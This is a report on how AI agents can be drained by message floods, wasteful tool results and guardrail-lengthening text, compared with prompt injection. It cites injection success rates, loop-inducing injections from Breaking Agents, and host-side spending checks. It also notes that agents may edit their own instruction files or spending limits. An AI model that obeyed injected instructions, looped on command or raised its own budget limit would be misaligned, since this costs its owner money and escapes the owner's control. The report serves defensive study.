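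The same paper tested whether the model itself could detect both kinds of attack by checking instructions before carrying them out. When asked whether an instruction might be harmful or break the rules, the model flagged every injection that tried to steal data and 84% of those that aimed at direct harm, but none of the instructions to repeat an action endlessly. When asked about deliberate malfunctions instead, it flagged 20% of these repetition instructions.

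Those models are old, and a current one might do better. But a polite question about Thursday would rightly pass either check, because nothing is wrong with it. To recognise a flood, the owner has to compare messages with each other or monitor the total.

### How often do injections succeed?

Anthropic reports prompt injection success rates when it releases a model. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the July 2026 figures for Claude Opus 5. They come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

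| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published this comparison and its own model ranked first, so an independent replication would be useful, particularly to check the large gap between companies.

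According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. This is a strong result, but it doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If attacks succeeded 2% of the time, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes in 129 independent tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The company has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so these results don't describe its newest models.

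The success rate of prompt injection also depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated a graphical interface and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

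Repeating a prompt injection therefore helps the attacker, but with diminishing returns. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would succeed within 20 attempts 98% of the time. The actual success rate was much lower even after 200 attempts, presumably because some tasks or attacks are much harder than others. Flooding an agent with polite emails doesn't have diminishing returns, because the agent processes the 200th email as readily as the first.

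Upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the 15-attempt rate by almost two thirds. Reading input still costs money after an upgrade, and a more capable model can cost more per token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, four times the price of Claude Sonnet 5.5. If an agent reads a fixed context of 60,000 tokens for each of 200 emails, the input would cost $96 on Fable 5.2 and $24 on Sonnet 5.5, without caching.

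A better model can help limit amplification, since it may detect that a tool is causing unnecessary work. But it can't avoid much of the work created by emails that contain no deception, because it has to read them to determine that they are unimportant.

### What injection defences leave uncovered

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted. Training can make the model harder to manipulate, but software outside it should check each action before it happens. The researchers recommend three methods from older computer systems, each with a different effect on a flood.

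Language models receive their owner's instructions and a stranger's email in one stream of tokens, with no boundary between instructions and data. Operating systems can enforce such a boundary by marking a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, so that incoming data can't run as a program. Defences such as StruQ (2025) label the untrusted text as data and train the model not to follow instructions in it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently found ways around this kind of labelling.

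Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop the polite emails. They contain no instruction that competes with the owner's, and the model still has to process them to reply, so the owner pays for those tokens whether they are labeled as instructions or data.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. A component called a reference monitor checks each requested action against a security policy and permits or rejects it. If the agent has no permission to open a tax folder, an injected instruction to forward the folder's contents fails even if the model tries to follow it.

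The polite emails require only permissions the agent needs anyway, namely reading mail, checking the calendar and replying. Least privilege can still make a flood cheaper for the victim, because an agent with fewer tools has fewer tool descriptions in its context. If a separate mail reader needs 6,000 tokens of fixed context instead of 60,000, 200 emails cost $3.60 in input on Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of $36. This saving is a side effect of least privilege, and it disappears if the mail reader passes every email to the full agent.

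CaMeL (2025) combines a model with this kind of outside control. The model writes a plan, and an interpreter carries it out while enforcing a policy. If the plan is complete before the agent opens an email, the email can't add steps to it. This design could stop a message from starting a loop, but the owner would still pay for one plan and one reading per message.

Permission to read a file doesn't limit where its contents may go. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and tracks them, so that software can, for example, stop an agent from sending location data to an outside website. Language models make this difficult because they mix all their inputs. At present, the safe assumption is that an answer carries the labels of everything the model read, so labels accumulate until every piece of text carries all of them.

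In the inbox case, a reply about Thursday uses a private calendar and goes to a stranger. A strict policy would block it, and a practical one would let the agent disclose whether the owner is free. This check happens only after the model has read the email and written the reply.

That order of events is the main limitation. The researchers state that "a prohibited action blocked before execution is not a security violation", which is reasonable for secrets and files, but in a resource-exhaustion attack the owner has already lost money by the time the action is blocked. Blocking can even increase the bill if the agent looks for another way to finish the task, as it did in the most expensive run of the first *Clawdrain* experiment.

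None of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* involves a drained budget or an outage. The paper's examples of actions that need checking are file access, commands, network traffic and changes to stored data. They don't include calls to the model itself. But the general approach would extend easily to spending, since a spending cap is also a rule that software enforces outside the model. Developers would have to write that rule separately, because a policy about secrets doesn't limit spending.

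Zhang and colleagues, who take a similar view, note that research on prompt injection usually defines success as diverting the agent from its task, whereas a denial-of-wallet attack can succeed without changing the task. A tool result can have the correct format, suit the task and break no content rule, yet still add to the cost of every later call. They therefore regard defences against injection and limits on billed content as complementary.

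### Cases that combine the two

Many attacks combine persuasion with volume. An injection defence helps more when the attack relies more on the model doing what the attacker wants.

| Type of attack | Examples | Would stopping injection stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure flooding | Polite emails, large attachments | No |
| Plausible content that invites more work | Padded tool results, endless research leads | Partly |
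| An outsider's open request for endless work | The relay between Ash and Flux | Only if the defence also checks who may assign work |
| Injected instructions to loop | *Breaking Agents*, CORBA | Yes, if the defence recognises harmless-looking commands |

Plausible content is hard to classify because the agent decides for itself to continue. In Forcepoint's simulation, the source returned further topics, as a useful source would, and the research assistant followed them. In Zhang and colleagues' simplest attack, a defence could remove the suggestion to call another tool, but the agent's owner would still pay for the padding.

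Malicious tools and skills that prescribe unnecessary steps are closer to prompt injection, because the agent follows the attacker's procedure. But agents have to follow some instructions from tools to use them. A legitimate booking service, for example, may also require several requests in a fixed order. Ignoring all such instructions would make the agent safer but much less useful. A defence that permits them has to judge which steps are reasonable.

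In the relay in *Agents of Chaos*, the outsider openly asked two agents to keep answering each other. The agents' mistake was to give an outsider the same power to assign work as their owner. They did not mistake data for an instruction, since a chat message is supposed to contain requests. The relay is prompt injection if the term covers any content that the model wrongly treats as having the owner's authority, but not if it requires a disguised command. For a defender, the definition matters less than the remedy, which is a rule that outsiders may ask questions but not start open-ended jobs.

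*Breaking Agents*, first released in July 2024, tested a prompt injection that drains resources by telling agents to abandon their task and repeat their last action. In 144 simulated test cases, agents failed 59% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 32% with GPT-4 and 88% with Claude 2. Without the attack, they failed between 9% and 15% of the time. The paper is often quoted for failure rates of over 80%, but only Claude 2 exceeded that level in these tests.

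In these simulations, the researchers added the instruction to the user's own request. An outsider who writes to somebody else's agent has no access to that request. The researchers also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for spreadsheets, and placed the instruction in different locations. The table shows how often the instruction caused a loop.

| Location of the instruction | Gmail agent | Spreadsheet agent |
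|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | 90% | 85% |
| The incoming email or the spreadsheet | 20% | 0% |
| The agent's memory | 0% | 0% |

For an inbox, 20% is therefore the more relevant result. An email that asked for one specific but irrelevant action succeeded 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that a direct command to do something email-related, such as sending a message, triggers an action more easily than a vague command to repeat the last step.

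The loop rate rose to 80% when the attacker controlled the spreadsheet agent, which passed its results to the Gmail agent. The Gmail agent apparently gave more weight to another agent's report than to a stranger's email. The 20% rate may therefore understate the risk to an owner who connects several agents.

Every loop in these experiments ended when it reached the software's maximum number of steps, which shows that an injected instruction could keep an agent busy until something outside the model stopped it. The experiments counted failed tasks, not tokens or money, so they don't show how much this would cost.

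All three models are long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The low rates for Opus 5 cannot directly replace them. In *Breaking Agents*, the models detected attempts to steal data far more easily than commands to repeat a step. A model trained to refuse harmful instructions may still follow wasteful ones, and a benchmark that concentrates on harmful actions would not measure this.

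### Can volume change what an agent does?

A large enough flood may also affect an agent's behaviour. If a stranger's messages fill the context, the software has to remove or summarise something, and it may remove an instruction from the owner.

In OpenClaw, the danger depends on where the owner put the instruction. A rule in one of the agent's instruction files remains available after the history is compressed, because the software sends those files again on every turn. A rule that the owner gave in conversation, such as "ask me before you reply to anyone about money", is part of the history and remains only if the summary includes it. According to *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before it compresses the history. This helps only if the agent recognises the rule as important and saves it accurately.

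An attacker needs hundreds of short messages to fill the agent's context, but far fewer if each message leads the agent to open a large file. At 16,500 tokens per message, about 57 messages would be enough on Sonnet 4.6 and about 13 on GPT-5.6. An outsider could send 13 files in a few minutes without attracting attention.

This applies mainly to direct chat messages, since Gmail messages leave only summaries in the owner's session. Separating direct messages by sender removes most of the risk, and so does writing important rules into the instruction files. Those files are not completely safe, however, because an OpenClaw agent can edit them.

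The available experiments offer only indirect evidence on how often a flood would erase a rule. Zhang and colleagues' tests with compressed history suggest that a summary usually keeps what the current task needs. A standing rule is more vulnerable because the current task may not need it until the rule applies.

A large volume of messages can also influence an agent that keeps all its instructions. On the copy of Moltbook, apparent agreement made agents more likely to accept false claims, and a flood of consistent but false messages might have the same effect on an inbox agent. Each message would contain only an opinion or a supposed fact, so a filter for injected instructions would have nothing to remove.

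An attacker who wants to do more than run up a large bill can also use a flood of messages to hide prompt injections and try more of them. For example, 200 emails can include 15 injections among 185 harmless questions, and an owner who sees only a busy inbox may not look for them.

### Is prompt injection harder to fix?

One argument is that prompt injection is a structural flaw, while excessive consumption is an ordinary engineering problem. Models read instructions and data in the same stream, and useful agents have to act on some of what they read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always find ways around defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

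Software can enforce a spending cap without judging whether an action is sensitive or harmful, and the cap works even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. Nobody has a precise definition of "sensitive" or "harmful" that software could apply in the same way to every action.

A spending cap protects the owner's money by stopping the agent, and a low cap also interrupts legitimate work. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a fixed cap of $0.10 on 24 legitimate workflows, the agents completed only 13.

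This objection is correct, but it applies to injection defences too. Removing an agent's access to files prevents leaks but also stops it from finding files its owner wants. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that outside controls can make agents slower and less useful. Defending against either attack therefore involves giving up some usefulness, but the protection differs. A spending cap limits the loss to a fixed maximum, while a more robust model makes a successful injection less likely without reducing the possible loss.

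The engineering argument is therefore convincing for limiting spending but much weaker for keeping the agent available. A cap can limit how much an agent spends on strangers, but someone still has to decide which strangers deserve it. A client's first email may look almost the same as an attacker's two-hundredth polite question. Telling them apart requires judgement under pressure from an attacker, which is also what makes injection hard to prevent.

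### Which threat is worse for a given agent?

For a private assistant with access to valuable information, prompt injection is usually the greater danger. As a rough comparison, 200 polite emails over a weekend would cost the owner about $37 at the *Clawdrain* baseline. If an attacker has a 2% chance of a successful injection within 15 attempts, the expected loss from injection is higher than $37 when a success would cost the owner more than about $1,870. With a 20% chance, that threshold falls to about $187.

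A leaked password, a fraudulent payment or published medical records could easily cost more than that. The percentages come from a benchmark, so the real chance for a particular inbox could be much higher or lower. The comparison would change only if the chance were far lower.

If the agent has no spending limit, a flood can become the more expensive threat. The faster flood considered earlier, with one message every ten seconds, would cost up to $1,616 a day. An injection with a 2% chance of success would have to cost the owner about $81,000 when it succeeded to match, on average, one day of that flood at its most expensive. Few personal assistants can cause that much damage, but an agent with access to a company's payment system could.

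Flooding is also the greater danger for an agent with few permissions and many visitors. For example, an agent that answers questions about a museum from public documents has no secrets to reveal and no money to transfer, so a successful injection might only produce an embarrassing reply. A flood could use up its monthly budget before a major exhibition opens. For an agent that passes urgent repair calls to a landlord, a one-night outage could matter more than the bill.

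## Can a flood be stopped before the agent reads it?

An ignored message costs almost as much as an answered one, so an owner saves the most money by stopping a flood before it reaches the agent's main model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, each blocked email saves up to $0.187 at the *Clawdrain* baseline. Ordinary software can do most of this screening for almost nothing, but every method can also block someone the owner wanted to hear from.

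### Accepting only known senders

The simplest control is a list of people who may write to the agent, which stops any flood from strangers, even if their messages look harmless. OpenClaw uses a version of this for direct chat messages by default. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, an unknown sender receives a short code, and the agent doesn't process the message until the owner approves that sender. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes stricter and looser settings, from ignoring all direct messages to accepting them from anyone. In group chats, the owner can also make the agent respond only when someone mentions its name.

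A stranger can stop newcomers from requesting access through pairing by filling the waiting list. OpenClaw keeps at most three pending requests for each of the agent's chat accounts and ignores the rest. Pairing codes expire after an hour, but someone with three accounts can take all three places and renew the requests every hour. This uses none of the owner's tokens, but it keeps new clients from requesting access. If the owner dismisses a request, the sender can make another. A longer waiting list would be harder to fill, but the owner would have more false requests to check.

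*Denial of Service*, a third-party threat model for an OpenClaw installation, calls pairing the most effective control available but warns that an approved user can still send unlimited messages. It estimates that 60 messages an hour at $0.50 each would cost $1,800 a day, though those figures work out to only $720. At the *Clawdrain* price, the same messages would cost about $269. An attacker who takes over an approved person's account could cause the same loss.

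The list of allowed senders also has to work as the owner expects. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22170 Detail* describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.22 with the optional BlueBubbles plugin. If the list was empty, the restrictions stopped working and strangers could write to the agent.

Anyone can also put a false sender address on an email. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how providers adopted standards, such as the Sender Policy Framework, that check whether a machine may send mail for a particular domain. Providers could then base a sender's reputation on an identity that was harder to fake. These checks catch someone who forges a client's domain, but not someone who registers a new domain and sends mail from it.

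A service for the public can't use a list of known senders. *Limitation to user usage* (2026), a customer request on IBM's ideas site, comes from an Italian university whose assistant answers students before they log in. The university fears bot attacks and wants to limit messages, conversations and sessions per user. But without a login, the software has to guess which sessions belong to the same person.

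### Limiting the number of turns

Suppose an owner allows the agent 100 turns an hour. In one hour, 100 people each send a genuine message and a stranger sends 900. If the messages arrive in random order and the software handles them first come, first served, only about ten turns go to genuine messages, so about 90 people get no answer.

At $0.187 per turn, the hour costs $18.70 instead of $187. The 100 genuine messages would have cost the same without a flood, so the owner can't detect the attack from the bill. The limit protects the owner's money, but users still lose most of the service.

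The stranger may need fewer than 900 messages. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, defines a simple limiter that admits a request if it has accepted fewer than a set number within the preceding period. If all senders share a limit of 100 requests an hour, a stranger who sends 100 messages at the start of an hour blocks everyone else until the hour is over.

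OpenPort instead counts each combination of access key and network address separately, which amounts to a limit per sender. In the example, let each genuine message come from a different person, let the stranger have m false identities, and let k be the number of messages that the software accepts from each sender per hour. The stranger can then enter at most m × k messages into the competition for turns, up to the full 900:

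**genuine messages served = 100 × 100 / (100 + the smaller of 900 and m × k)**

The table gives the result for a strict limit and a looser one.

| False identities | Genuine messages served, one per sender | Genuine messages served, five per sender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 95 |
| 10 | 91 | 67 |
| 50 | 67 | 29 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 180 | 36 | 10 |
| 900 | 10 | 10 |

When the flood comes from a single address, either limit restores nearly all of the service. An attacker with 180 false identities can completely defeat the limit of five messages per sender. Defeating the stricter limit takes 900, but that limit also cuts off an honest client who sends three short messages instead of one long one.

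The value of a per-sender limit depends on how much a new identity costs. A new email address can be free, while a phone number usually costs something. Counting by domain makes fake email identities more expensive, but then all Gmail users share one allowance.

Such a limit can also block legitimate senders. This can happen in Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin whose computers relay messages for one another. *onion message jamming in the lightning network* (2026) describes a flood that triggers rate limits across the network, so that computers drop legitimate messages along with the spam. An attacker can also route one message back and forth between two victims more than 500 times, so that each treats the other as the source and limits it. An agent that receives messages through a mailing list or another agent could likewise block the intermediary instead of the attacker.

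Many owners would do better to combine a limit with a list of known senders. Suppose 80 of the 100 genuine messages come from people the owner already knows, and the software reserves 80 turns for them. The other 20 genuine messages compete with the flood for the remaining 20 turns, so each has about a 2% chance of being answered. A new client is still almost certain to be ignored, but the agent serves 80 people instead of ten.

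The way software refuses a message also affects the load. OpenPort recommends telling a rejected client when to try again, because clients that retry immediately add more traffic. Legitimate clients will wait, which at least prevents a second flood of retries.

### Counting what a message costs

The $18.70 bill assumes 100 ordinary turns, but a question about Thursday and a long document each count as one turn. If each message led the agent to read a 125,000-token research paper in full, the extra input would add $0.375 per message on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the hour would cost about $56 even with the 100-turn limit.

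Size limits address this. SC Media reports that OWASP advises restricting the size and complexity of inputs as well as their number. An attacker can try to get around a size limit by splitting a long text across several messages, though a per-sender limit may catch this. The attacker can also send a short message that links to a long page, which a check on the message alone will miss. Size limits do almost nothing against the weekend of polite emails, because those emails are already short.

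Some software counts tokens as well as requests. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents running at the same time, tracks both per minute and pauses agents when little of the provider's quota remains. Traefik's *Token Rate Limit & Quota* describes a commercial tool that uses the token counts model providers report. One version allows short bursts of heavier use, and the other gives agents a fixed allowance for each period.

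Token counts are reported only after a call finishes, so a large call can exceed the limit before the software can measure it. OpenClaw's *Gateway Plugin*, an add-on that shares its name with OpenClaw's central process, instead estimates a request's tokens beforehand and rejects the request if it is too large. But an estimate for one call doesn't show how many tools the model will call next, so the owner also needs a control that acts during the turn, such as a spending cap.

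### Merging messages

Merging messages doesn't block any senders, but an attacker can avoid it fairly easily. OpenClaw merges only text messages that one sender writes in quick succession, so a flood still produces separate turns if it comes from many accounts, arrives slowly or has a small file attached to each message.

Messages that can't join the current turn wait in a queue, which can overflow. OpenClaw's *Command queue* gives a default limit of 20 waiting messages per session. When the queue is full, OpenClaw drops the oldest messages but keeps short summaries of them. An owner can choose to drop them without a summary or reject the newest message instead.

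When the owner shares a session with strangers, a flood can reduce the owner's waiting request to a summary under the default setting. If OpenClaw rejects new messages instead, the owner may be unable to add one while a stranger's messages fill the queue. Giving each sender a separate session avoids both problems, because each session has its own queue.

### Sorting messages before the agent reads them

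Fixed rules can sort the remaining messages without calling a model, for example by setting newsletters aside or moving replies to the owner's own emails to the front. But an attacker who learns the rules can write messages that satisfy them. A small model can judge messages that no rule anticipated. At $0.10 per million input tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 could sort 1,000 emails for about six cents if each call used 560 input tokens and ten output tokens. Answering them all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost up to $187.

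The main drawback of sorting messages before the agent reads them is that the sorter makes mistakes. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) simulated large groups of agents that had to find one another by message. They deliberately sent enough spam that agents reading in order of arrival missed every relevant request. With a simulated sorter that classified 89% of messages correctly, requests reached about half of the relevant agents.

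The worked example gives a similar result. If the sorter misclassifies 11% of both kinds of message, it passes 89 of the 100 genuine messages and 99 of the 900 from the flood. The agent can answer only 100 of these, about 47 of them genuine, compared with ten without the sorter. But the same sorter would also discard 11 genuine messages in an hour without any flood. Sreedhar and colleagues found that a real model, too, often classified genuine requests as junk, even when nobody was sending spam.

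Polite emails are much harder to sort. If the sorter can't distinguish them from genuine questions, it passes both at the same rate, and the number of genuine messages served falls back to about ten.

When an agent has time to read very few messages, it can help to let a more capable model choose them from one-line descriptions. In another test, where agents could read four of 32 messages, a model choosing this way found the one that mattered in 77% of cases, while every other method found it less than half the time. But this method used nearly five times as many tokens as reading only the right message. The study also left out messages written to manipulate the model's choice, which an attacker would probably send.

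### When the filter becomes the target

A filter that uses a language model costs money to run, and an attacker can try to raise that cost. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on guardrails, which are models that check each action an agent proposes before software carries it out. A guardrail acts later than a mail sorter, but both have to read text that a stranger wrote.

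The researchers used an automated search to find text that made one open model, TS-Guard-8B, reason at great length, then tried the same text on other models. In this part of the study, the attacker could only place text where an agent would read it and didn't know which guardrail the agent used. The attack could succeed even when the guardrail gave a correct verdict, because the guardrail had already used the time and tokens.

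The new attack made the guardrails' reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as harmless text of similar length did, across eight models and three collections of agent tasks. TS-Guard-8B is one of the eight, so the results show that the attack transfers to the other seven. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, six earlier attacks, including OverThink and Engorgio, lengthened the reasoning by at most a fifth. Those attacks are designed to distract a model from its task, whereas the new one makes the guardrail carry its own safety analysis too far.

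Zhou, Wang and colleagues adapted the attack to four kinds of working agent. The table shows the largest increases they report, except where it gives an average.

| Agent | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Code agent (OpenHands) | 36.3 times | No separate figure |
| Group of agents (LangGraph) | 115.8 times | 148.2 times |
| Web agent (BrowserGym) | 39.3 times on average | 131 times |
| Desktop agent (OSWorld) | 18.4 times | 14.4 times |

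The 148-fold delay comes from a single check that lasted over 12 minutes. The text in that case arrived in a message between agents, and the average delay for such messages was eightfold. But one slow check can also delay agents that never saw the text. In a group of agents that shared a guardrail, the others waited about two minutes, and the group's throughput fell by 23.3%.

The desktop result is weaker evidence about what outsiders can do, because that guardrail normally gives a short answer and stops, and the researchers had to force it to continue. Someone who can only place text on a page couldn't do that. This suggests that a mail sorter could be safer if it used a model that returns a one-word label under a tight output limit. An attacker might still trick the model into choosing the wrong label, but couldn't make it write for 12 minutes.

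The researchers tried three defences. One was a prompt-injection classifier, which gave the attack text a less than 0.1% probability of being an injection. The text is fluent and resembles ordinary safety guidance, so such a classifier has little to detect.

The researchers also tested a 30-second limit on each check, using ten shopping tasks. The difficulty is deciding what the agent should do when a check runs out of time, and they tested both proceeding and stopping.

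| Condition | Tasks completed | Tokens used by the guardrail per task |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 793 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 31,203 |
| Attack, proceed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 2,409 |
| Attack, stop after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 5,644 |

With only ten tasks, differences of one or two completions could be chance, so the agent's behaviour is more informative. When the agent was set to proceed, it submitted a payment without a completed safety check. When it was set to stop, the software blocked 34 of 55 actions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues therefore consider the limit a failure in both settings. However, the limit lowered the owner's bill by cutting the guardrail's token use by 92% in one setting and 82% in the other.

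Unlike a guardrail, a mail sorter that runs out of time can leave a message unread for the owner to look at later. A flood could fill the folder that holds these messages, but the agent wouldn't act on unchecked messages or lose them.

The researchers also argue against using a more capable guardrail, saying that such models follow the planted structure more faithfully and reason for longer, but their results are mixed. In the web test, the same text increased token use 39.3-fold with GPT-4o mini but only 4.5-fold with DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason. Part of the gap may come from the baseline, since a model that already reasons at length has less room for a large proportional increase. An owner can't assume that a stronger filter will be either safer or more vulnerable.

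### Charging the sender

All these methods still let an attacker send a flood with little effort. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed increasing that effort by making a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each email. The puzzle takes some work to solve, but the recipient can check the answer almost instantly. Hashcash, which Adam Back introduced in 1997, works this way. The sender searches for a number that, combined with details of the email, produces a code beginning with a required number of zero bits, k. The search takes about 2^k attempts on average, while checking takes one.

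A puzzle that takes one second to solve adds only 15 minutes of computing to a flood of 900 messages. If processor time costs five cents an hour, the puzzle would have to take the sender's computer almost four hours per email to match the $0.187 that an uncached turn can cost the owner. An honest stranger with an old phone would give up, while an attacker who controls other people's machines wouldn't pay for the time.

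Charging money avoids the wasted computing, but card fees are too high for small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard fee of 2.9% plus $0.30, which is more than an ordinary turn costs. As an alternative, it describes x402, a protocol that lets software pay automatically in stablecoins. These are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar.

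People have begun to apply this to messages. Milne's *talking to agents* demonstrates an address where agents pay to contact him. He gives the price as $1, though the transactions he shows from June 2026 were for $0.10 each. At least two came from test agents, so the demonstration shows that the payments work but not that they deter spam. Base's *x402 agents* describes chat agents that answer some requests for free and charge for others. *Agent-OSI* (2026) proposes that the sending agent pay for storing a message until delivery. This payment would cover the disk space, but the recipient would still pay for the computation needed to read the message.

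A $0.20 fee paid to the owner would cover an ordinary turn on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a flood of short messages would no longer drain the account, but it could still crowd out other people. If the software charged only for messages it served, taking 90 of the 100 turns available each hour would cost the attacker $18, which a determined rival might be willing to pay.

Sreedhar and colleagues tested a refundable deposit instead. Agents first read messages that carry a deposit, and the sender gets the money back if the recipient reads and answers the message. Under heavy spam, with only genuine requests carrying deposits, the method found about 60% of the relevant agents in groups of 1,000 to 16,000. In a separate test, attackers who paid half the required deposit gained no priority. When attackers paid the full amount, agents read messages in order of arrival, and when attackers paid double,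 agents read no genuine requests at all.

The refund rule has another weakness in the inbox case. The agent answers every polite question, so the stranger would recover every deposit and could reuse the money. The owner would have to decide afterwards which answered messages deserved a refund, which takes the attention the system was supposed to save.

Fees also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. A student asking a university about enrolment or a tenant reporting a leak may have no stablecoins and no reason to get any. Sreedhar and colleagues point out that a deposit shows only that the sender is willing to pay, which doesn't make the message useful. An owner could exempt known senders and charge strangers only during a flood, but a new client who wrote at that time would still have to pay or wait.

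## Can spending be limited during a run without stopping useful work?

Filters and limits on senders let some unwanted messages through, and they have no effect on a malicious tool that the agent calls while doing its owner's work. Once a run has begun, the owner can still limit the loss by having software check the agent's spending before each new model call. It is hard to set a limit that stops an attack early but leaves enough money for a long, legitimate task.

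### Why the limit belongs outside the model

A model chooses its next step from the text in its context. If a tool result suggests that one more search would help, the model can reasonably search again, even if it has already done so forty times for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues call this "local cost blindness". The software around the model can add up the cost of all the searches and compare it with what the owner agreed to pay.

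Agents sometimes abandon a pointless task by themselves, but not reliably enough for an owner to plan a budget around it. In 11 runs of one attack on Llama 3.3 70B, the median run ended after its first model call, while the longest processed over 2,400 times the input of its first call.

Software could show the model how much money remains, but the model might misjudge the number or ignore it. The agent may also be able to change its own spending limit. In the cryptocurrency-wallet setup that *I-HITL* (2026) examines, changing the limit requires a one-time code emailed to the owner, but the agent also has access to email. The owner therefore has to prevent the agent from changing the limit or getting any password or code that changes it.

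### Four checks before each model call

Zhang and colleagues put four checks in the host, the software that runs the agent and decides whether to make another model call. They tested each check at three settings.

| Check | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context size, per session | 20,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Context size, per model call | 8,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
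| Growth since the previous call | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| Growth relative to the first call | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Rounds of tool use in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cumulative cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth check compares each model call with the one before it. Let p₁ be the number of input tokens in the session's first call, and let Δp be the number by which the latest call exceeds the previous one. At the moderate setting, the host stops the session if:

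**Δp > 10,000, or both Δp > 2,000 and Δp > 3 × p₁**

The second condition catches growth that is small in absolute terms but large for that session. If a session starts with 1,000 tokens, a tool result of 3,500 tokens is enough to stop it. If it starts with 60,000, only the 10,000-token condition matters in practice. The 2,000-token minimum prevents false alarms when a very short prompt triples in length.

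These thresholds fit the short sessions in the experiments but would stop many real agents. An ordinary request on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw used 60,593 input tokens, so the moderate size limit would stop the agent before it finished its first task. Without caching, the same request would also exceed the $0.10 cost limit. Reading a 125,000-token research paper would trip even the relaxed growth check. Zhang and colleagues advise against copying the experimental settings into real deployments.

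### Recorded attacks and attackers who know the limits

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks at each of the three settings, using software that goes through an old session's token counts and determines where the checks would have ended it. The checks would have stopped all 41 attacks at every setting.

The growth check did the most to limit spending. In a test on six attack sequences, one of each type, the researchers switched off one check at a time. With all four checks on, five of the sequences cost between $0.008 and $0.024 before the host stopped them. Without the growth check, these five lasted two to four calls longer and cost between $0.100 and $0.151. Removing any other check made no difference to them.

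The sixth sequence, which sent the agent from tool to tool, cost $0.128 with or without the growth check. It exceeded the $0.10 limit because the host totals the bill after each call and can only block the next one. An owner who wants to lose at most $0.10 has to set the limit lower, by roughly the price of the most expensive call the agent can make.

A recorded attacker can't react to the defence, whereas a real one could notice that sessions end early and send smaller results. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by building seven sequences with full knowledge of the moderate thresholds. One added 9,999 tokens per call, just below the growth limit, and the context-size check stopped it at the third call, at a cost of $0.103. Others grew slowly over many calls or made the model write long outputs, and hit the limit on tool use or the cost cap. None cost more than $0.105.

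The researchers wrote these number sequences for an offline test, so no attacker was searching a live agent for a weakness. The results are good evidence that an attack designed to avoid one check is likely to trigger another. An attacker with time to experiment could still find a combination that the researchers did not construct, but the cost cap would limit how much the attack could spend in a single session.

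In live tests, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two. In separate tests with real MCP tools, the checks blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless four-step tasks finish.

The moderate growth check also caused few false alarms, interrupting two of 1,050 harmless runs (0.19%). Both runs had begun with unusually short prompts, which made normal growth look large. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens caused no false alarms and stopped all six attack sequences too, but it let through 26.1% of the average attack. An adjusted growth check let through 5.1%, also with no false alarms. A ceiling is a reasonable choice for an owner who wants a single simple rule.

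The harmless runs averaged only about three turns each, however, so the low rate of false alarms says little about long tasks.

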